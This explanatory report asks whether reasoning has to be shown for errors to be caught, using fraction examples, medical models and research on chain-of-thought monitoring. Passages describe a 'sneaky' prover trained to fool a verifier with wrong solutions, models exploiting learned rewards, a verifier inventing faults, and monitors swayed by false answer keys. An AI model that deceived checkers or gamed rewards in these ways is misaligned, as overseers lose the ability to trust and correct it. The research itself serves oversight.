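# Does Reasoning Have to Be Shown for Errors to Be Caught? The Case For and Against, in People and in AI Models

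## What it means to show reasoning, and why it might be needed to catch errors

Showing one's reasoning means giving other people the steps behind an answer as well as the answer. Teachers ask pupils to do this, appeal courts ask it of judges, and developers and users now ask it of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One common argument for showing reasoning is that it lets somebody else catch mistakes. A stronger version is that a checker will miss some errors unless the reasoning is shown.

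A pupil asked to simplify 16/64 strikes out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom and writes 1/4. The answer is right, since four times 16 is 64. Given 13/34, the same pupil strikes out the two 3s and again writes 1/4, which is wrong, since four times 13 is 52. A teacher who saw only the answers would mark the first correct and might assume the second was a slip. The working shows that the pupil used the same invalid rule both times. The 6 in 16 stands for six units and the 6 in 64 for six tens, and a number can be cancelled only if it divides the whole numerator and the whole denominator.

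Mathematicians call the trick anomalous cancellation. In *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023) describe it as a mathematically inaccurate method even where it reduces the fraction correctly. Weisstein, in *Anomalous Cancellation*, lists the only four proper fractions with a two-digit numerator and denominator on which it works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Leaving aside denominators that end in zero, there are 360 such fractions in which the numerator ends with the digit that begins the denominator, as in 16/64, and the pupil's rule fails on 356 of them.

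Multiplying out to see whether 1/4 is right tests the answer (an outcome check), while looking at what the pupil crossed out tests the steps (a process check). The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI, where most tests score only the final answer, so a chain of steps whose errors happen to cancel gets full marks.

### What gets shown

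A language model produces text a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the text before it, so a model that writes out intermediate steps can use them when it answers. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Any model will produce one if prompted to, but in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) distinguish models that are only prompted this way from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. That training rewards the final answer and mostly leaves the trace ungraded, so it shapes the trace mainly through the answers the trace leads to. Korbak and colleagues argue that when a task needs a long enough series of dependent steps, current models have to use the trace as scratch paper for intermediate results.

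The trace is a model's closest equivalent to the pupil's crossings-out, but readers often don't get to see it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank the available material from closest to the model's computation to furthest from it: the numerical activity inside the network, the raw trace, the summary or filtered version that a provider may release in its place, and the explanation on the user's screen. A summary can omit hedges and changes of mind that would help a checker judge how confident to be, and it can make the reasoning look tidier than it was. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, left proprietary models such as GPT-5 out of their comparison because the companies' interfaces return only summaries.

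A justification, by contrast, is an explanation that a person or a model writes for a reader after reaching the answer. A judge who decides a case and then drafts the opinion is writing a justification, and so is a chatbot that answers first and explains when the user asks why. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite written court opinions as an example of how a complex system can earn trust by supporting its decisions clearly enough for others to spot errors. A justification can support a decision that clearly and still omit what actually led to it.

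Most published mathematics consists of justifications in this sense. Hales (2008), in *Formal Proof*, points out that mathematicians write ordinary proofs for other mathematicians, so they skip routine steps and assume a great deal of background. A formal proof supplies every inference down to the axioms, which makes it less intuitive to read and less prone to logical error. Harrison (2008) describes such proofs as written in an artificial language with a fixed set of permitted steps, usually designed so that a mechanical process can verify the result. Whether the proof passes doesn't depend on how the mathematician found the theorem.

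### Four properties of a piece of reasoning

The pupil's working on 16/64 is easy to follow, easy to check and true to what the pupil did, but it is not correct. These four properties are separate, and a text can have any one of them without the others.

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow the reasoning, whether or not it is correct. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way, so a trace that pursues wrong approaches can still get the top score if a person can follow it. For example, a manager might give a job to an old friend because of the friendship, but write that the friend's interview answers showed a better grasp of the market. The note is legible because anyone can follow it, but the answers showed no such thing, and nobody who missed the interview can check the claim.

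Some researchers use "legibility" more broadly, and Roytburg and colleagues complain that the field defines it inconsistently. Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible to people if they accept it when it is correct and could not be fooled by a similar-looking wrong one, however the model arrived at it. This report calls that idea checkability, meaning how reliably a given reader can tell sound reasoning from unsound with the tools they have. Suppose an engineer guesses a result from a graph and then writes a ten-thousand-line formal proof of it, with a faulty step in the middle. The client cannot follow a line of the file but can run a proof-checking program, which rejects it. The file is checkable for that client, although it is illegible and unsound and does not show how the engineer got the result.

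Faithfulness is how far the stated reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences. Nobody can yet read a language model's internal process well enough to compare it directly with the text, as Emmons and colleagues note, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, describe a simple test in which researchers alter a step the answer should depend on and see whether the answer changes. Faithfulness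 alone doesn't let other people check the reasoning. A clerk's private shorthand might record exactly what the clerk did with a column of figures, including the step where a 7 became a 1, but colleagues who can't read the shorthand can't use it to find the error in the total.

Soundness is a property of the argument itself. An argument is sound when each step is correct and the steps together support the conclusion. Nwadike and colleagues call this validity and distinguish it from faithfulness, because a trace may reflect exactly what a model relied on and still be mistaken. (Logicians use "valid" more narrowly, for an argument whose conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true.) Suppose a student guesses the answer to a number theory problem, then copies a correct proof from a journal for a friend who knows no mathematics. The proof is sound, but the friend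 cannot follow it, would have accepted a garbled copy just as readily, and learns nothing from it about how the student got the answer.

### What counts as catching an error

Detecting an error means saying that it exists, while localising it means naming the step where it occurs. A checker can detect the mistake about 13/34 without knowing its cause, because a quarter of 34 is 8.5, not 13. To localise the mistake, the checker needs to see the steps that led to it.

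Two figures describe how well a checker detects errors. Suppose someone reads 100 solutions, 20 of them faulty, and flags 18 of the faulty ones along with 24 of the 80 clean ones. Sensitivity, the share of errors flagged, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Specificity, the share of clean cases passed, is 56 out of 80, or 70%. More than half of this checker's flags are false alarms. A checker who flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so the claim that people "find more errors" when they see the reasoning means little without both figures. Shown reasoning could easily push the two figures in opposite directions, since a suspicious reader has more to object to in a long derivation. Fluent reasoning can also lead a trusting reader into overreliance, which is accepting a wrong answer from an adviser or a model.

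Kirchner and colleagues formally define checkability in the same terms, using a "prover" that writes solutions and a "verifier" that accepts or rejects them. Completeness requires that the helpful prover always gets the problem right and that the verifier always accepts its solution. Soundness requires that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same type could write. This amounts to 100% sensitivity against an opponent who is trying to get errors accepted, and they acknowledge that neither people nor models will reach it in practice.

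A monitor is a person or model that reads another system's reasoning or actions and flags problems such as errors, cheating or sabotage. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict whether a model's behaviour has such a problem from what the monitor is shown. Li and colleagues add that the term makes sense only relative to a class of monitors, and only if those monitors do better than some baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict.

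### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the case for requiring people and models to show their reasoning comes down to five claims:

1. Some errors that matter cannot be seen in the answer.
2. The checker can follow the reasoning.
3. The reasoning shown is connected to what produced the answer.
4. Checkers who see the reasoning find more errors than checkers who do not.
5. Requiring the reasoning neither spoils it nor costs more than it gains.

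The importance of showing the reasoning actually used depends on what the checker wants to know. A client who wants to know whether a bridge will stand can rely on a sound calculation no matter who wrote it or when, even if the designer first chose the dimensions by instinct. An employer who wants to know whether race influenced a hiring decision needs the real reasons, and a well-argued substitute is worse than no explanation.

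Researchers can test premise 4 directly by giving some checkers only the answer and others the answer with its reasoning, then comparing the two groups' sensitivity and specificity. The premise could be false even if the first three are true, simply because people skim. The last premise concerns the effects of demanding that reasoning be shown. People and models whose reasoning will be graded may start writing for the grader. The demand also imposes burdens, including the time it takes to write and read the reasoning.

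### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

If shown reasoning is a precondition for catching errors, then no error can be caught without it. This is false as a claim about all errors. The mistake in 13/34 is a counterexample, because anyone who can multiply can find it without seeing the working. The claim therefore has to specify which errors and which checkers it covers.

The 16/64 example only partly supports the view that reasoning must be shown. A teacher who has only that one answer needs to see the working to catch the error. If the teacher can also set a second fraction of the same form, picked at random, the answer will expose the faulty rule about 99 times in 100 without any working. Further tests are easy to set in a classroom but much harder to devise for a murder verdict or a one-off decision to launch a rocket.

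Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give the distinction between necessary and sufficient a mathematical form for AI monitors. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning trace, O the output, and Y the property that the monitor is after, such as whether a piece of code cheats its tests. Let δ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the trace as well as the prompt. They prove that

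0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X), the mutual information, measures how much the trace reveals about Y to someone who already knows the prompt. It follows that a trace with no information about the output cannot help. A trace that does carry such information may still not help, because the information may concern some other feature of the output. Actual monitors also fall short of the ideal, either by misreading what the trace implies about the output or by misjudging the output itself.

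In this model Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so the trace would not help a perfect monitor that could read the output. Outside the model, too, seeing the reasoning can be necessary only if the method is wrong but the answer is right, as with 16/64, or if the checker cannot judge the answer without it, as with a calculation too long for anyone to repeat.

A separate claim is that showing the reasoning is sufficient for an error to be caught. Doron Zeilberger's foreword to Ekhad (2017), *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations*, retells a counterexample from the writer Haim Shapira. While teaching probability to engineering students, Shapira arrived at 16/64 and cancelled the sixes in front of the class to get 1/4. No student commented for more than a minute and a half. This is only an anecdote, but one such case is enough to show that visible reasoning doesn't guarantee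 that errors will be caught.

The most modest claim is that shown reasoning helps, meaning that checkers catch more errors with it than without it, at an acceptable rate of false alarms. This could be true even if shown reasoning were never necessary or sufficient for catching errors. But it gives weaker support to a rule requiring reasoning to be shown. Anyone who wants to catch a serious error must insist on seeing the reasoning if there is no other way to catch it, but if the reasoning only helps, they have to weigh the effort it takes against that of other checks, such as setting the pupil another fraction problem.

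## Errors that a correct answer hides

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of computer model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), the most accurate models were neural networks, whose workings nobody could read. On one set of records a neural network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each risk factor. (The score, known as AUC, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

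The team also trained a less accurate model that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, but according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, those the team consulted thought the rule probably reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care they needed.

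Testing the model on past patients could not expose this. Researchers test such a model on records held back from training, and the asthmatics in those records had also gone to intensive care and mostly survived. A low predicted risk was therefore correct for them and raised the model's score. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) adds that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer needs to know who will die under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know who would die without it, and the records contained little evidence about that for asthmatics.

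The neural networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowered risk. The team knew several ways to remove this pattern, but did not use the networks on patients because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care that made them look safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

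Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model, made up mainly of one graph per risk factor, on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. In the new model, asthma again seemed to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original study had missed.

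Doctors could have found the asthma error without reading any rules, by comparing the network's results for two imaginary patients who differed only in having asthma. But they would have had to think of testing asthma first, whereas the graphs showed the effects of chest pain and lung disease without anyone having to choose them for testing. The graphs also showed the model's actual calculation, which a language model's reasoning trace may not do.

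### Correct physics answers with false steps

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested how well AI monitors find errors in reasoning when the answer gives no sign of them. They used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each answered every question in numbered steps, which produced 237 reasoning traces. Nobody planted any errors. The researchers labelled each trace for whether the final answer was correct and, separately, for the first false step:

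- 130 traces had a correct answer and no error.
- 83 had a wrong answer.
- 24 had a correct answer and a false step somewhere on the way.

These labels are less certain for steps than for answers. Physicists read 174 of the traces, two AI models debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The physicists and the AI models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the answer was correct, but only 79.3% on whether the trace contained an error. When both named a false step, they chose the same one about half the time. The lead author settled the labels for 16 of the 24 traces that matter most here.

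Eight monitors, ranging from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, then judged whether each trace contained an error and named the first false step. Each monitor worked under several conditions. In one, it saw only the problem and the trace. In another, it also saw the reference answer, with a warning that the answer might be wrong. In a third, it saw the answer with a guarantee that it was correct and a note that a correct answer can still follow a false step. In a fourth, it gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the guaranteed answer and could change its verdict.

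The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A monitor that flags either everything or nothing gets 0.5.

| What the monitor saw | Balanced accuracy | Faulty traces where it named the first false step |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and trace only | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Also an unverified answer | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Also a certified answer | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| A certified answer after a first verdict | 0.783 | 41.8% |

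Nearly all the extra errors caught in the rise from 0.637 to 0.796 came from traces with wrong answers, so the rise may overstate the improvement in checking. When the monitors had the certified answer, they flagged 29.9 percentage points more of those traces. On the 24 traces with a correct answer and a false step, they flagged 8.3 points fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.6 points fewer to 3.0 points more. This result gives no evidence of a gain on those 24 traces, but it doesn't establish a loss.

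A program without any physics knowledge would have scored higher than the average monitor by flagging every trace whose final answer differs from the reference answer. It would pass all 130 clean traces, for a specificity of 100%. It would flag all 83 wrong answers and miss all 24 hidden errors, for a sensitivity of 83 out of 107, or 77.6%. The average of the two is 0.888, which is higher than any of the eight monitors scored without the answer (the best, Fable 5, scored 0.844). The 24 misses lower the program's score only a little because they make up less than a quarter of the errors, and sensitivity is only half of the score.

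On the 154 traces with correct answers, the same program flags nothing and scores 0.5. The monitors did only slightly better, averaging 0.586 without the answer and 0.597 with the certified answer.

### Certifying the wrong answer

Yeadon and colleagues then kept the traces the same and changed only the answer they gave seven of the monitors as correct. For 82 of the traces with wrong answers, they told the monitors that the trace's own wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of traces flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the monitors were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. Stronger monitors were not protected from this effect. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of these traces when given no answer and 19.2% when given the false one.

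In 177 cases, a monitor that had not seen an answer identified the exact first false step. When shown the true answer, it passed only 2 of those traces, but when shown the false answer it passed 98, so the false answer suppressed correct and specific objections.

The reverse experiment used 50 clean traces and presented another model's wrong answer to the same question as correct. The flagging rate rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor reported an error in a step of the derivation, though the researchers had judged the physics sound.

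An answer key can be right often enough to deserve weight and still contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the exam's questions and judged 16 of the official answers to be incorrect or physically defective. They gave the monitors corrected answers, but a developer who used the original key could easily repeat the false-certificate experiment by accident. A monitor's score with the key is also weak evidence of how it would perform on a problem that nobody has solved.

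### How many of the hidden errors mattered

About 16% of the traces with correct answers contained a false step, but most of those steps didn't affect the answer, so the figure may support the first premise less strongly than it appears to. Eight were part of an approach the model later abandoned or a claim it later corrected. Seven were in side remarks outside the scope of the question. Another seven were slips in algebra or arithmetic that didn't change the result, as when the same wrong factor appeared twice and cancelled out.

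Only 2 of the 24 were failures in the argument that supported the answer. Part of one question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when the player fits a mute. The model said it falls, but argued this from the amplitude, which is a different quantity. The answer was right because the added mass lowers the frequency too. The other question asked how many values in a series lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of them were equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but its count was right because both are below 14.

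Two traces in 237 is less than 1%. Someone who wants only the answers loses nothing by missing the other 22 errors, though a student who copies out the derivation might learn something false. The rate may well be higher elsewhere. Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions to make lucky guesses less likely, and their labellers could see the correct answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to overlook. These were also ordinary mistakes, and a model trying to hide sabotage behind an acceptable result would have reason to produce more of the serious kind.

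### Rewarding the steps instead of the answer

The same problem arises in training, because rewarding a model for correct answers includes rewarding correct answers reached by luck. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of training on final answers and training on steps, using primary-school word problems. For outcome-based training, they had a model write many solutions and trained it on those that ended in the right number. For process-based training, they trained it to imitate full solutions written by people.

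The two versions got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% for outcome training and 22.3% for process training. Among solutions with correct answers, human raters found at least one false step in 19.8% of those from the outcome version and 11.4% of those from the process version. Both figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The first would be 7.9% if both raters had to object to a solution and 31.7% if only one did. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote in an earlier step that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

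Uesato and colleagues' best system cut the share of correct-answer solutions with a false step to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work. It used a reward model, a second model that scores solutions, trained only on whether final answers were correct. Even so, the reward model's judgements of individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, and with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier to learn than working out the answer. In mathematics a bad step usually spoils the result, and they warned that the finding might not hold in other fields. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings for it.

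Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels. When this model chose among many candidate solutions to each problem, its choice had the correct answer 78.2% of the time. On a set of recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. But they graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so although the results show that checking steps helps to find correct answers, we can't tell from them how many of the chosen solutions contained errors.

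Developers nonetheless went back to rewarding answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains that its developers scored reasoning tasks with fixed rules because a model is more likely to exploit a learned reward. DeepSeek had tried rewarding steps and dropped it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons: steps are hard to define outside mathematics, intermediate steps are hard to judge as correct or incorrect, and the model being trained learns to get high scores for steps without reasoning well. By September 2026, *Where the Verifier Fails* described reinforcement learning on checkable answers as the dominant recipe for mathematical reasoning.

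Human step labels are also expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) reviews attempts to replace them. One method rates a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the correct answer. This is still an outcome check, so it can give a high rating to a false step that doesn't prevent a correct answer. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

It is hard to say how much bad reasoning survives answer-based training. *FAPO* (2025) reports flawed reasoning in 20–40% of solutions with correct answers, a share that fell during training. Some of these flaws are probably false alarms. The judge was Qwen3-32B, which flagged 62% of clean traces when Yeadon and colleagues used it as a monitor without the reference answer, though their physics questions may have been much harder for it.

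DeepSeek has since returned to rewarding reasoning, at least for proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. They trained a verifier to score each whole proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and used the scores to train the model that writes proofs. At first the verifier could earn full reward for giving a bad proof the right low score even if it invented the faults it listed, so the team trained another model to check that the faults were real. Using a lot of computing power, the finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90.

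### When testing the answer is enough

Anyone can check that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the factors were found. Uesato and colleagues accept the general point and recommend outcome feedback wherever a reliable and complete measure of success exists.

In medicine, a more ambitious version of this objection holds that doctors should trust careful tests of what works over accounts of why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. On this view, a hospital that rejects a more accurate model because nobody can interpret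 it will miss diagnoses it could have made.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to several writers who have suggested that putting readability first may be a "lethal prejudice". They reply in part that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate one they can't read, which matters because an accurate model does patients no good if their doctors won't use it.

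Supporters of testing also reply that, in the asthma case, the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. They would therefore test a model on the exact decision it will inform. This reply is correct but incomplete. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading their graphs as cause and effect, but a full test of the admission decision would have meant sending some asthmatics home to see what happened. They point out that changing patients' care to collect such data is usually unethical. Reading the rule revealed the danger without putting anyone at risk.

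Multiplying 83 by 97 settles the question because it tests the whole claim in the case at hand. A trial or test set, by contrast, gives an average over the people in it, which can hide a serious fault that affects a rare group. If one pneumonia patient in 10,000 has a particular condition, there is about a 65% chance that a random sample of 4,352 patients includes nobody who has it. An average can also go out of date when conditions change, much as the pupil's cancelling rule works on 16/64 and fails on the next fraction.

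Some outcome checks are weak. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a model earned a reward for code that passed the tests used in training but failed a stricter set. About 48% of these programs were actually wrong (95% interval, 36% to 61%). The others included sound code that the stricter tests had rejected by mistake. A programmer can write better tests, which will often take less work than reading the model's reasoning.

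Other tasks have no answer that can be tested separately from the reasoning. To check a mathematician's claim to have proved a theorem, someone has to check the steps of the proof. The same difficulty can arise with an ordinary factual question, where the answer may be correct but the person asking can't tell. Uesato and colleagues give this as a case where people need to see an answer's sources before they can rely on it.

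## Legibility: whether a reader can follow the reasoning

When nobody can test an answer separately, a checker has to read the steps that led to it. The second premise is that the checker can follow those steps. A checker can almost certainly follow a pupil's work on a fraction problem. But a language model may write several thousand words before it answers, and it writes them to reach the answer, whether or not anyone else can follow them.

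### Scoring a trace

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind score each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. For legibility, a trace gets 4 if the person who asked the question could follow all of it unaided, 2 if they could understand only some parts, and 0 if it is gibberish or in a different language from the question. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the trace. Filler text gets 0, and a trace gets 4 if someone with the user's expertise could follow it to the answer without having to work out any substantial step alone.

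They illustrate the scores with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4, so the longest side is 5. The question is in English, and the model's final answer is 5 every time.

| What the trace contains | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras's theorem by name, then all the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, without the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only the last step, √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
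| The complete argument, in German | 0 | 4 |
| The numbers, scattered through a story about clouds and birdsong | 2 | 2 |
| The complete argument, then a switch to an invented "Newton's law of triangles" that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The step √25 = 5 is easy to follow, but a reader who sees only that step can't check where the 25 came from. The German trace leaves nothing out, but most English speakers would need a translator to check it. The last trace gets full marks despite the nonsense at the end, because the reasoning needed for the answer is there and a reader can follow it.

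Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, does the scoring. Its legibility scores fell sharply when the researchers put traces into code or an invented language, and its coverage scores fell when they deleted paragraphs. They then had it score traces from five reasoning models that had solved hard problems. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%.

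These near-perfect scores support the second premise less than they seem to. A capable AI rater may fill in gaps that a person couldn't, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's ability affects which steps a trace can skip without lowering its score. They also excluded every trace with a wrong answer to measure legibility separately from ability, since a model often writes confused text when a problem is too hard for it. That makes sense for their purpose, but someone looking for errors will often be reading those confused traces.

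### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues introduced the idea of training a language model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. They adapted a game that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021 for yes-or-no questions. In their version, a large model (the prover) writes solutions to primary-school word problems. A much smaller model (the verifier), typically trained with about a thousandth as much computing power, reads each solution and scores how likely it is to be right. The researchers use the correct answers in training, but the verifier isn't shown them when it scores a solution.

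Each round of the game has two phases:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. They train the prover to get high scores from that verifier. The prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for convincing solutions with the right answer, and in the sneaky role for convincing solutions with a wrong answer.

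The next round starts from the original copies of both models. The only change is that the verifier's training data now includes solutions from the last round's provers. A trick that fooled the previous verifier is less likely to work again, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

The reward depends on how a solution compares with the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for those attempts. The reward R that worked best was:

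- R = V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- R = −V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer doesn't suit the role
- R = −1 if V′ is zero or below

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions that score 3, 1, 1 and −1. The average is 1, so the first has a V′ of 2 and gets a reward of 2 if its answer is right or −2 if it is wrong. The other three get −1 even if they are right. An alternative reward that prioritized having the right kind of answer gave worse results. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to spot mistakes.

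They also proved that, if provers could produce any text, the game would have a stable outcome if and only if the solutions were perfectly checkable. Real models have no such guarantee, but the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier as the rounds went on.

The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder to see. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, gives an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly made Shawna 9 but then wrote that five times 9 is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The multiplication in the third-round solution is all correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the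 error.

The verifier has to be smaller than the prover, but not too small. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable, and one solution to the same problem gave a total of 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a tiny verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to it.

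### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 paid raters 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. After dropping four raters who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements. The solutions came from the model before the experiment, the helpful prover after each round, and a version trained only to get the right answer.

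The version trained only on answers became very accurate, but it worked through each problem several times in different ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible. According to OpenAI, raters made nearly twice as many mistakes on solutions from this highly trained version as on those from less trained versions. By the end of the game, raters judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's.

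The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained on answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the model trained on answers alone.

The experiment is good evidence that training on answers alone can make reasoning harder for people to check. It is weaker evidence of how much keeping the reasoning legible lowers accuracy. The prover had to use the same text to solve the problem and to convince the verifier, and Kirchner and colleagues say this may have made it less accurate. They could also have stopped the answer-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read. The problems were so easy that most adults could have solved them without the model's help, given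 more than 45 seconds.

There is less evidence on how well people evaluate solutions written to deceive them. Raters became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

### Translating a finished solution

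Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could use whatever method gave the best answers and another could turn the result into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver model solely on getting the right answer, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier will accept it. The translator's sneaky counterpart is given both the solver's solution and the correct answer, and has to write a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

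On 1,024 primary-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A model that Kim and Lee trained on the ordinary game was right only 22.3% of the time, but this comparison may overstate the benefit of translation, because that model had no room to think before writing its proof. All of the models were small and fairly old, and the solver got only 9.6% right before training. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but they did not test whether people could check them more easily.

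A translation justifies the solver's answer but need not show how the solver reached it. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution, which is a much weaker condition than faithfulness in the usual sense. Suppose the solver is given 16/64 and strikes out the sixes to get 1/4. A good translator has to keep the 1/4 and give an argument the verifier will accept, so it might write that dividing the top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4. That argument is correct and easy to check, but it leaves out the solver's mistake. This is fine for a reader who needs only this fraction, but a teacher would lose the only evidence that the solver can't be trusted with 13/34, where striking out the threes gives a wrong answer.

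In the version of the game that Kim and Lee analyse mathematically, the translator gets a higher reward for a convincing text even when the solver is wrong, so on those problems it is rewarded for the same thing as the sneaky translator. In training, they gave a negative reward when a wrong answer came with an above-average score, but this works only for problems with known answers.

Developers could avoid some of these losses by keeping the solver's original trace along with the translation. Readers could use the translation to check the answer and the original trace, if they could follow it, to see how the solver worked.

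### Too long to follow

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, eight of whom said they read traces sometimes or often. Each tried to follow a trace that contained errors, find the faulty steps and explain what had gone wrong. Several called the trace too long, repetitive or badly organised. Four said they couldn't connect conclusions to their premises because the model corrected itself, branched off or revised earlier steps. Nine people are too few to show how common these complaints are, and newcomers may well find traces harder to follow.

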